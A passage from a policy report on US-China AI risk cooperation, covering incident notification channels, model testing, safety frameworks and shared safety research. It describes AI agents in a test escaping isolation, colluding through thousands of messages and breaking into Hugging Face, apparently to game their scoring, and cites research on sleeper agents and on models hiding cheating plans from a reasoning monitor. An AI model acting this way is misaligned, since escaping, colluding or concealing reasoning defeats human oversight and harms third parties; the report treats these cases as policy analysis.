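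Experts disagree about definitions even when national rivalry is not a factor. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from an international meeting, lists inconsistent definitions among its main findings, along with late detection and response capacity that "exists on paper only". An unofficial group could make progress on definitions at little risk. Elmgren and Koh recommend building a shared template from three public sources: the OECD's reporting framework, the AI Incident Database, and the AI harm classification framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

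A government can only pass on what it knows, so companies must first report incidents to it. Triolo put this step before any agreement on thresholds. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is too slow for an emergency line, and the report goes to the state rather than the federal government. China's rules set shorter deadlines but cover cybersecurity in general. The forum post *AI incident reporting* describes a December 2023 draft that set out four levels of severity and required reports on the top three within an hour. The final rules took effect in November 2025 and give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report and most others four.

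Elmgren and Koh admit that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would open the channel anyway because waiting for reporting to mature could take too long. That is reasonable as long as each side knows how slowly the other learns of incidents on its own territory.

A severity threshold can include more than the damage already done. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a framework that rates harm on a five-level scale, then considers whether containing the incident requires help from other countries and whether any irreversible harm reaches them. The framework also counts near misses if they expose a risk that other developers share. Near misses are valuable in aviation for the same reason, but AI near misses are among the most revealing things a government could report, because the other government might never have learned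 of them otherwise. The two countries could leave near misses out of urgent notices and discuss them later in general terms.

The channel also needs named contacts on each side. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department with CAISI for the US, and the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, for China. The State Department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, which exchanges notices under arms control agreements. These pairings combine diplomatic practice with technical knowledge, but the Treasury has led the American side of the talks so far, and Asia Society found that no single US institution is clearly responsible for the subject. A CAISI evaluator could also disclose too much, since she may have tested the model in question. Having a second official check a written form before it is sent would reduce that risk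 more than excluding her would.

Regular practice would show whether the line works. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends a standing dialogue with agreed notification procedures and a review after each incident, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Unofficial groups could run exercises before the governments do. These groups should base the scenario on a published incident, because an evaluator who invents one may draw on something she has seen at work.

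An exercise should also separate information sharing from incident reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notification that something has happened. Engineers need technical detail to learn from one another's failures, but an official deciding whether her country is under attack needs very little of it.

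### What each line of a notice would reveal

Suppose that a notice had seven fields.

| Field | What the receiving government could do with it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Search its own network records for the same hours | How long the sender took to notice |
| Systems affected | Warn the owners of similar systems | Weak points, if the entry names equipment and not just the service |
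| Whether contained | Decide how urgently to act | How well the sender controls its own AI |
| Help requested | Block traffic or preserve records | What the sender cannot do alone |
| Model | Look for copies and judge how bad things could get | That an unreleased model exists, and roughly how strong it is |
| Method | Close the same gap in its own defences | How to repeat the attack, and how skilled the model is |
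| Cause | Judge whether the event was an attack | How the developer trains, tests or restrains its models |

The first four fields can be filled in without revealing much sensitive information. "Contained" could be answered with yes, no or unknown, and the sender can request a specific action without explaining why they need it.

The other three details (the model, the method and the cause) need more care. If the model is already on sale, naming it reveals little, though the incident itself may reveal a new ability. If the company has not released it, the notice can say "an AI agent operated by a US company". The method matters most to the maintainer of the faulty software, and the sender can tell the maintainer privately, as security researchers routinely do. For the cause, the receiver mainly wants to know whether the sender believes the event was an accident. The notice can answer that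 in one word, without an engineer's explanation of why the model misbehaved, which could reveal much of the training process.

Governments faced a comparable problem after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after instruments in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and the United States, the United Kingdom and China are all parties. It requires a state to notify others of an accident that may send a significant release of radioactive material across a border. Article 5 lists what the state must then supply, as far as it has the information:

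- the time, the nature of the accident and, where appropriate, the exact location;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the assumed or established cause and the likely course of the accident, as relevant to the release across borders;
- the general characteristics of the release, including its quantity and composition where practicable;
- the weather and water conditions needed to forecast its spread;
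- the results of environmental monitoring;
- protective measures outside the site, whether under way or planned;
- how the release will probably behave over time.

Most of the information required by the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident concerns what has escaped and where it is going. A neighbouring country can decide whether to keep children indoors without seeing the reactor's blueprints. The convention also asks for the cause, but only as it relates to effects abroad, and an AI notice could use the same limit. If AI agents are spreading through a flaw in a common program, the country being notified needs to know which program, but not what reward the developer used in training. The convention also lets a state mark information as confidential and choose whether to report accidents outside the convention's main scope, including those with nuclear weapons. A second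 convention, adopted at the same time, covers requests for help.

Radiation releases are easier to define and detect than incidents involving rogue software. Radiation is measured in standard units, so governments can agree on what counts as a large release, and neighbouring countries can detect it with their own instruments, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. A government that finds an intruder in its networks may be unable to tell whether a person or a model is behind it, or whose model it is. A government that receives a notice about an AI incident therefore has less chance of checking the information in it.

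### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Fortune*.

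Nobody could have sent a useful AI notice on 11 July, because OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own test. The first realistic day was 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. Assume that the channel had existed and OpenAI had called the US government at once. The notice might have read:

> Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents operated by a US company gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a US website for sharing AI models. The company is containing them and believes this was an accident during a test. We are checking for effects outside the United States. Please preserve network records from 11 July and tell us of any related activity in China. We will send an update within 24 hours.

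This notice gives the time, the system, the state of containment, a request and a one-word cause. It leaves out the model, its test scores and the method of intrusion. Chinese officials would have had a reason to want it, since Chinese companies publish open-weight models on Hugging Face and many Chinese developers use the site. It is less clear whether anyone would have been expected to send it. The intrusion meets Triolo's suggested trigger but probably not Chan's. It is doubtful that it meets Elmgren and Koh's definition, which requires a danger to life or property that calls for a large-scale response.

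OpenAI made its role public before the end of July, so Beijing would have learned of it from the notice only days before the public did. A foreign intelligence analyst would learn much more about American AI from the reports published on 26 August than from the notice. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would score them.

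Some facts would have remained sensitive even after the reports were published, including flaws their owners had not yet repaired, the exact steps an attacker could copy, the design of unreleased models, and details of how OpenAI separates its test systems from the internet. None of these would have helped a Chinese official decide whether China was in danger. The case is favourable, though, because an American company chose to publish. A military laboratory in either country would be unlikely to do so, and a notice about its accident might be all the other side ever learned.

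The Center for American Progress wanted the US government to go further and open the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident, at which the Chinese could ask questions. It quoted Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown centre and once sat on OpenAI's board. She thinks honestly showing what Americans observe, and what they are doing about it, is "a huge way to influence China". A briefing would probably be more persuasive than a form. But an engineer who answers questions on the spot can't check each reply with a colleague, and the Chinese will ask about whatever the reports left out. Briefers could work from the published reports and take further questions in writing.

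### Would governments use it honestly?

Sending a notice means admitting that one's safeguards failed, and sometimes that a model can do more than the other side thought. How much this gives away depends on what the receiver would have found out anyway. If American AI agents are inside a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese may already be looking at them and wondering if they are under attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way. A notice would then reveal little and might prevent retaliation. Notices are much harder to justify for an accident that stays inside a laboratory, which is a good reason to limit urgent ones to incidents that could cross a border.

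If the operators also exchange routine test messages, for example every week, an outsider who learns that they were in contact cannot tell from that alone whether there has been an incident. Triolo thought that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

A more practical worry is that nobody will answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for crises. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said the shoot-down had not created the right conditions for a conversation. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline also went unanswered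 in 1999, after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan.

Elmgren and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, because governments often suspend military contacts to show displeasure. This would help only somewhat, since China suspended climate talks as well as military ones when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. A written notice is a better solution because it informs the recipient even if they are too angry to respond, whereas Austin needed someone to talk to. It is also faster than the Defense Telephone Link, which requires 48 hours' notice of a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. An official who had requested a call when the Hugging Face intrusion began would therefore have spoken to China on the day it ended.

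China might also demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think this is less likely if both governments believe they need the warnings. They point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Dishonest notices are harder to deal with. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, exaggerate a danger so that its rival shuts down a useful system, or report something trivial to see how the other side reacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government finds 100 intrusions by foreign AI agents, of which 70 are accidents and 30 are attacks. The other country sends an accident notice for 63 of the accidents and, as a cover story, for 15 of the attacks. Of the 78 notices, 15, or 19%, are then false. A notice should therefore lower the receiver's estimate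 of the chance of an attack from 30% to 19%, which is only moderately reassuring. If the other country sent a cover story with every attack, 30 of 93 notices, or 32%, would be false, and receiving one would give no reassurance.

The receiver can check parts of the notice against its own records. If the affected systems are on its own networks, it can confirm which systems they were and when the incident happened, and these details are also among the least revealing. It usually can't check the model or the stated cause, so a short notice loses little credibility by leaving them out. Godek and Elmgren's reviews after each incident would also let both sides compare what they were told with what they later found.

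In the same example, the channel could make silence dangerous, because a receiver who hears nothing should raise its estimate of an attack from 30% to 68%. The other country sends nothing in 22 of the 100 cases, and 15 of those are attacks. But the other government may be silent because it does not yet know that the intruder came from its country. OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended to trace it to its own agents, and during that week the US government would have had nothing to report. The two governments could agree to draw no conclusion from silence in the first days. They could also add a second form, which a government that has found an intruder could use to ask whether it came from the other country. This would give the other government a reason to ask its companies.

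## Model testing and company safety frameworks

The two governments would need an incident channel less often if developers found dangerous abilities before releasing a model. The US government has also shown interest in discussing testing. In a November speech, according to The Straits Times, Bessent looked forward to an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That phrase could cover harmless topics, such as the rules for choosing an auditor, or sensitive ones, such as the methods American laboratories use to measure how well a model can hack.

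Talks about testing can cover four subjects: who tests models and when, how to make tests reliable, how to test for a particular dangerous ability, and how particular models scored. The risk of a leak generally rises in that order.

| Subject | A typical question | What an answer could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests, and when | Should an outsider test a model before its release? | Almost nothing, if speakers describe rules and not cases |
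| Making tests reliable | How can a tester tell whether a model has seen the questions before? | A little, if the advice only matters for very strong models |
| Testing for a dangerous ability | What should a test of hacking skill include? | How to get more out of a model, and what to aim for in training one |
| Results | How did the unreleased model do? | How strong a company's or country's AI is |

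### Organising tests and making them reliable

Participants can say a great deal about how testing is organised without describing any model. Guest and Williams suggest discussing how much access an outside auditor needs, how to reward rigorous and independent audits, and how to get testers to look for problems that seem unlikely. Participants could also compare who pays the auditor, whether the developer sees the report before the regulator does, and whether a model needs new tests after an update.

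The US and Chinese governments have both publicly favoured some form of AI testing. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements by officials and experts in the two countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for a testing system based on levels of risk, and the US AI Safety Institute aimed to help develop a shared set of safety tests. The collection is not systematic, and the institute has since become CAISI, with different priorities. Still, participants in a meeting could start from these published positions without revealing new ones.

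Reliability is a more technical subject, but much of it is equally safe to discuss. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data included some of the test questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the model has memorised the answers to 30, and it can solve 40% of the rest. It gets 30 + 28 = 58 right, and a tester who doesn't know about the overlap will estimate its ability at 58% instead of 40%. Chinese and American testers both have this problem, and neither reveals anything sensitive by admitting it.

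Bucknall and colleagues also think that cooperation would help with testing models in several languages, which requires people who know each language and culture well. A British tester may not notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Chinese. A Chinese colleague would notice, but the two testers should discuss only models that have already been released.

Advice on reliability can leak information when it comes from experience with a very strong model. Guest and Williams point out that some lessons about testing only matter once a model reaches a certain level of capability, so sharing one implies that the speaker has worked with such a model. Speakers can avoid this by relying on published research.

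The order of the four subjects is a rule of thumb, and open-weight models are the main exception. A score on an open-weight model reveals little, because anyone can download the model and repeat the test, but a new method for testing how well the model can hack could be valuable. Results on open models are more likely to cause political trouble than to leak secrets. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they trailed American ones in both performance and security. The evaluation exposed no Chinese secrets, but Chinese participants may now suspect that an American who proposes to compare results wants to publish another unfavorable comparison.

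### Why elicitation is sensitive

Elicitation is the set of methods testers use to get a model's best performance on a task. A model that fails when asked plainly may succeed when asked more skilfully, and an attacker may have more time than the tester to find the right approach. A safety test that stops the first time the model fails can therefore miss a dangerous capability.

The same skill makes a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved the performance of language models on many tasks. Testers use it to find a model's limits, and developers have built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

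Suppose a model solves 20 out of 100 programming tasks when a tester asks plainly and 60 when she uses a better method (the numbers are invented). If she explains the method to foreign colleagues, they may be able to triple the score of a similar model of their own without training a new one. If she tells them only that the model solved 60, she discloses how strong it is but not how to match it. She could avoid disclosing either the score or the method by saying only that testers should try several approaches before they call a model safe, which is less interesting but still useful.

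A good test is sensitive even without the elicitation methods, because a developer can use it to improve the capability it measures. If a developer has trained ten versions of a model and one is much better than the others at finding flaws in software, it has a one in ten chance of picking that version at random. With an accurate test, it can pick the right version nearly every time, train ten more from there and repeat the process. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers tend to pursue high scores on any demanding public test in this way, which is welcome if the test measures safety.

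Guest and Williams note that a government might prefer a rival to be bad at measuring its own offensive AI, since a rival who doesn't know what its models can do will find it harder to plan an attack with them. But such a rival could also release something dangerous by mistake. Guest and Williams accept that sharing even the most sensitive tests could serve national security if the rival seemed likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to attack, though they don't estimate how likely this situation is. American officials would probably not consider China unlikely enough to attack at present, given that Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen summit that "dangerous" Chinese models were already in use in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

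### Offensive and evasive capabilities

Guest and Williams distinguish between two kinds of dangerous capability. People can use offensive capabilities directly to attack others, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon. Evasive capabilities would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. Guest and Williams consider it safer to share tests for evasive capabilities.

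Their argument rests on elicitation. Testers often have to make a model more likely to show the ability they are looking for, so teaching someone to test for weapons knowledge partly teaches them how to obtain it. The same is true of evasion, but it is harder to imagine a government using a model's ability to escape its owner as a weapon against another country, because the owner would be the first victim. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to test well for evasion, and little reason to fear what the other will do with the method.

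They raise several doubts about their own argument. A government might still worry about a rival learning to build systems that evade oversight, even if it can't say why the rival would want to. Some tests suit only certain model designs, so describing a test could reveal the design. Their most serious doubt is that a model good at evasion is usually good at acting independently, which is useful for almost everything. They cite METR's early work on whether models could copy themselves and survive without human help. That work may have improved the measurement of independent action in general, and so could help anyone trying to build better agents.

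That doubt has become more serious since it was raised in May 2024. Developers now compete to sell agents that work alone for long periods, so a method for measuring and improving that independence has commercial value. The intrusion into Hugging Face also made the two categories harder to separate. OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking, an offensive capability, when they got around their isolation and attacked an outside company. A model uses much the same skills to break out of its test environment as to break into someone else's computers, and a rival could use those skills.

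Organisers can keep most of the benefit of Guest and Williams's distinction by narrowing it to tests of what a model tends to do when given the chance, rather than what it is able to do. Testers may check whether a model tells the truth about its mistakes, or whether it leaves its monitoring software alone when the software gets in the way of a task. Training a model to do better on such tests makes it more honest and obedient. That could have some military value, since armies also want reliable software, but less than a more capable agent would. Results on unreleased models would remain sensitive.

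Bucknall and colleagues judge evaluations in general to be a more challenging area for cooperation than research on verification or shared protocols, though they stress that this is no reason to avoid the subject. One reason is elicitation, and another is that testing for hacking or weapons skills can require secrets from those fields. Joint testing, unlike conversation, also creates a risk that either partner could tamper with the models or test systems, because the partners may need privileged access to them.

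The two assessments differ partly because Bucknall and colleagues considered joint research by rivals, while Guest and Williams considered two-day meetings. They also differ on which tests are safe. Bucknall and colleagues recommend tests for false or biased content, which need no secret knowledge. They also see less risk in evaluating the tools that monitor a model than in evaluating the model itself. The second suggestion needs a limit, since a detailed list of what a monitoring tool misses would help someone evade it.

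Tests for harmful content are technically safe to discuss but politically awkward, because the two countries disagree about which content is harmful. One Chinese standard that Wasil and Durgin quote lists violations of "core Socialist values" among the main risks of generated text. It also requires a provider to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day. An American who helps improve such tests may be helping to improve censorship. Participants could avoid the problem by discussing only tests for plain factual errors, such as a wrong dose for a common medicine.

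### What allies do

Allied governments can cooperate on model testing much more closely than participants in any Track 2 meeting could. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, before its release. They tested its abilities in hacking, biology and software development, and published a report in December, about two weeks after the model went on sale. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American testers found that o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model they tested. If an engineer mentioned a result like this in private conversation, it would be a leak. The institutes could publish it because OpenAI had agreed to the test and its customers could already use the model.

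The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, chose easier material for its pilot exercise. Testers from several countries examined an open-weight model made by Meta for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages, not for weapons or hacking abilities. Small differences in method affected the scores. The members have since removed "safety" from the network's name and continued joint testing.

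The pilot used two pieces of free software, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore. Inspect runs tests and records the answers, but the user chooses the questions and the model, so users can share the software without sharing any sensitive test. Chinese researchers can already download Inspect, so discussing how to use it discloses nothing. The danger of a hidden backdoor is also smaller because anyone can read the code.

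An unofficial group could copy the pilot with little risk of leaking sensitive technology. American, British and Chinese researchers would each run the same published test on the same open-weight model, using the same software, and then meet to work out why their scores differed. They should agree beforehand on the exact instructions to give the model. If each team chose its own, the teams would be competing to get the best performance out of the model, and the highest-scoring team would have to explain its methods.

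China does not belong to the network, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Their account of the spring and summer of 2026 also suggests that even allies cannot count on access to American models. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. It set up a project to help selected organisations protect their systems, and the project grew to 150 members in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

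On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Such an order applies to allies as well as rivals unless it includes an exception. Foreign testers, including British ones, may therefore need permission from the US government as well as from the developer.

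### The position of British testers

British testers' most sensitive knowledge belongs to the American developers who voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test unreleased models. The US government could decide that the benefits of telling China something about an American model outweighed the harm, but the British government could not properly make that decision alone. If a developer suspected that its test results had reached Beijing through a meeting in Oxford, it could stop sending models to the institute. Britain would then lose much of the expertise that made its testers worth inviting.

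These testers also know about several competing companies, and their vague remarks can reveal more than they might expect. Suppose a tester says that the four models her team examined last month solved 40% of a set of tasks on average. Three of them are on sale, and her listeners find that each solves 30%. They can then work out that the fourth, unreleased model solved 70% (4 × 40 − 3 × 30 = 70), even though she never named it or gave its score.

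The institute publishes some of its findings, and its staff can safely repeat those. It is harder for them to respond when a Chinese colleague asks whether a published trend is continuing, because an honest answer would draw on confidential tests and a sudden refusal may also be informative. The simplest remedy is to refuse all questions about unpublished results at every meeting, whatever the results show. Britain could also send people who write Inspect or design rules for auditors, instead of those who have just tested an American company's next model. Although they would know less about current risks, they would be better informed about the subjects that are safe to discuss.

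### The Chinese counterparts

China has no single equivalent of the British institute. The Cyberspace Administration requires companies to assess the security of many generative AI services before offering them to the public, and much of this work concerns content. TC260, the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, sets out what companies should check. By 2024, under the standard that Wasil and Durgin quote, providers also had to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, though the standard covered political content at much greater length.

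The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks for Chinese models. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does work closer to that of British and American testers. In 2025 its researchers published tests of Chinese and foreign models for risks including hacking, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, deception, self-copying and collusion between agents. Staff at CAISI would recognize these categories, so the laboratory's researchers are natural partners for discussing how to test, but they could also make good use of an American elicitation method.

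As of mid-2024, China had not announced a safety institute, according to Wasil and Durgin. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association links existing organisations and has served mainly to represent them abroad. A foreign convener can write to it, but should also ask which member runs the tests under discussion. Experts on content rules and experts on biological dangers would need different safeguards, and might have little to discuss with each other.

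### Company safety frameworks

A company safety framework sets out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Early examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. Most developers publish their frameworks, so participants can compare them line by line without revealing anything. Bucknall and colleagues class frameworks under protocols, the area where they found the least risk.

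At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and say what they would do if a model reached one. Thirteen of them did not yet have a safety framework and agreed to publish one by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In December 2024, CAICT released voluntary safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The CAICT commitments cover some of the same practices, such as red teaming, but are less specific about thresholds. A Track 2 group could usefully compare the two documents, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did with military terms.

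Some good practices may also be unknown to one side. Guest and Williams cite a 2023 survey in which experts agreed strongly on measures such as risk assessment before release, outside audits and restrictions on how customers can use powerful models. The institutions listed for the respondents were all Western, so the survey could not show what Chinese experts would have added or rejected.

At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed a stricter approach, in which developers would have to show their national authorities that a model would not cross agreed red lines. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before training or release.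 The scientists also wanted monitoring to continue after release, because testing gives only a rough picture of what a model will do.

In this proposal, a developer reports to its own government rather than a foreign one, which removes most of the danger of leaks. The format of a safety case is also safe to discuss. A finished case for a real model would be riskier to discuss, because it would put the model's design, weaknesses, test results and the elicitation behind them in one document. Participants who wanted to practise could write a case for an open-weight model, which everyone can examine, or for an imaginary one.

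The main risk in discussing safety frameworks is revealing how a company has applied its own. A developer may tighten security for many reasons, but a framework specifies in advance which ability calls for which safeguard. Suppose a company has promised to add a layer of protection once a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. An employee who mentions that the company added this layer in March gives her listeners good reason to think it had such a model then, and her remark may be their only clue if outsiders can't see the safeguard.

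Listeners who learn that a company has activated stronger safeguards could wrongly infer that its model needs them. When Anthropic activated a higher level of safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it was acting as a precaution and had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic announced this publicly, so its staff could discuss it freely afterwards. When safeguards have not been announced, participants can ask what a company should do if a model reaches a threshold without asking whether one has. They can also ask who can waive a safeguard, and may learn more about whether a framework works from the answer than from the date a company applied the safeguard.

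### Bessent's planned exchange

Bessent's exchange of testing practices was still a plan after the Shenzhen summit. The September statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" but don't mention testing. Xi's remarks on AI in Shenzhen, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), don't mention it either.

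Read narrowly, "best practices" covers who should test a model before release and how to make the results reliable. Both topics are suitable for officials to discuss, and unofficial groups could prepare for those discussions by setting out what each country's published rules already require. The words "before their release" need more care. Officials can safely discuss when a test should happen, but one who illustrates the practice with a recent case will be talking about a model that the developer's rivals have not seen.

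MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a fuller agenda, in which technical experts from both governments would regularly share testing protocols, red-teaming methods and other ways of assessing risks, without requiring concessions from either side. Their initial list has three risks: AI that enables cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create or use, and unreliable AI that could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. They would leave access to American models off the agenda.

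Their arrangement avoids haggling but does not prevent leaks, because two of the three risks, cyberattacks and weapons, are offensive capabilities. An American expert could give away an elicitation method without anyone demanding a concession. The officials could limit discussion of those two risks to agreeing that developers should test for them and deciding who should see the results. They could discuss unreliable AI in more detail, since learning how to catch defective code or a mistaken recommendation gives a rival little offensive power. The examples should still come from published cases, because describing how an AI system at a real power station fails would also show an attacker where to start.

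## Sharing and funding technical safety research

A developer whose tests reveal a dangerous ability still needs a way to make the model safer. Researchers in rival countries could help one another do this, but many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, including for attacks. Participants can discuss funding more freely than methods, because they can talk about budgets without explaining how the methods work.

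### Safety methods that add capability

Safety techniques differ in how much they also make a model more useful, which is called their capabilities externality. Suppose a model gives 50 useful answers and 20 harmful ones to 100 requests. Two techniques each cut the harmful answers to 5, but the first leaves the useful answers at 50 and the second raises them to 80. If an American researcher explains the second technique to her Chinese colleagues, they get a safer model that is also better at whatever its owner wants.

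Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a large externality of this kind. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, with 175 billion weights. The models trained with feedback also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on some tasks.

The basic method is now public, so discussing it in a meeting leaks nothing. Guest and Williams worry more about techniques for improving the feedback that people give during training, which make a model safer and more capable. They expect that sharing many other technical safety insights would spread some capability too.

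Bucknall and colleagues mention another kind of externality, which the example with the two techniques leaves out. Safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment without making it better at its task. An army that can't trust a model to report its own mistakes will keep it away from important work. A technique that solved this problem might not raise any test score, but it could let the army start using a model it already had.

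### Three lower-risk areas

Guest and Williams name three areas in which they think experts could share technical insights without adding much capability. One is multi-agent safety, which aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact with each other. Even simple programs can fail at this, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within an hour. They think such research adds little capability because it improves the interactions between systems, not the systems themselves. The United States and China also have a special reason to work on it together, since an American system and a Chinese one could cause a failure that neither owner could prevent alone.

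Power aversion means keeping a system from acquiring money, computing power or influence that its task does not require. These things help with almost any long-term goal, so a system might seek them even if no one tells it to. A power-averse system may be less capable than an ordinary one, because it holds back on tasks that require a lot of influence. Researchers had produced mathematical proofs and toy-environment examples of power-seeking, but in 2024 Guest and Williams did not find the real-world examples particularly compelling.

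Anomaly detection means noticing when a system behaves unusually, for example because it has received an input very different from its training data. It works mainly as a safeguard and can slow a system down. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If a detector catches 9 of the harmful actions but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, staff must check about 1,009 alerts a day.

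Guest and Williams warn that research in any of these areas could still reveal how strong a country's AI is if the techniques depend on details of particular systems. For example, an engineer might complain that her team gets 1,000 false alarms a day, and later mention that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. Her listeners could divide the first number by the second and learn that her company's agents take about a million actions a day. A researcher who explains how he stopped an unreleased model from buying extra computing power also reveals that the model was able to buy it. Participants can avoid both problems by using examples from open-weight models or published experiments.

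Participants can also discuss what published findings imply. Guest and Williams give the example of research on "sleeper agents", in which scientists trained language models to deceive and found that existing safety techniques did not remove the deception. The finding implies that developers should not rely on those techniques alone. A Chinese developer who takes it seriously becomes more careful but learns little about building a stronger model. For this reason, sharing a failure is often safer than sharing a success, provided the failure did not happen in a secret system.

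### Whether the list still holds for agents

Guest and Williams published their list in May 2024, when most people used AI one conversation at a time. Developers now run many agents together, which weakens the case for treating multi-agent safety as a single low-risk topic. If a product consists of many agents, better interactions between them make it more capable. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a lead agent directing several helpers did about 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. The helpers were weaker models than the single agent, so the gain came from dividing up the work and using more computing power.

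An organiser can narrow the topic by using the categories in a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field. The report divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but get in each other's way. A method for preventing it would help anyone who wants to run a large group of agents, including an attacker.

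Agents collude when they cooperate against the wishes of the people responsible for them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. A method for detecting the messages they exchanged would have helped OpenAI stop the intrusion, but it would not help anyone organise a similar attack. Meetings can also reasonably cover conflict between agents with different owners, because each country controls only one side of the interaction. Participants should use civilian examples, such as trading programs, since discussing how military systems respond to each other could reveal how to provoke them.

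Research on power aversion has remained a better candidate for sharing, although it may make agents easier to deploy. Banks and armies will both give more work to an agent that never exceeds its permissions. But the research would not give agents new skills, and their restraint could prevent an accident that harmed both countries.

The case for sharing anomaly detection now depends more on how much detail is shared. In 2025 OpenAI researchers used one model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they trained the model to avoid setting off this monitor, it often kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. A rival with a detector's full design could train agents to get past it in the same way. Participants can share the lesson that developers should be wary of training a model against its own monitor, without handing over a monitor that anyone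 relies on.

### The nuclear lock that the United States shared

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied the transfer of the permissive action link to the Soviet Union. This device has almost no capabilities externality in the narrow sense. It requires a code before a nuclear weapon can detonate, but does not make the explosion larger or the missile more accurate.

The Soviet Union learned how such a lock worked in principle, but not the sensitive details of the American weapons that contained it. Soviet engineers did not need those details because they would fit any lock to weapons they had designed themselves. Knowing the principle also did not help them open an American lock, since they still lacked the code.

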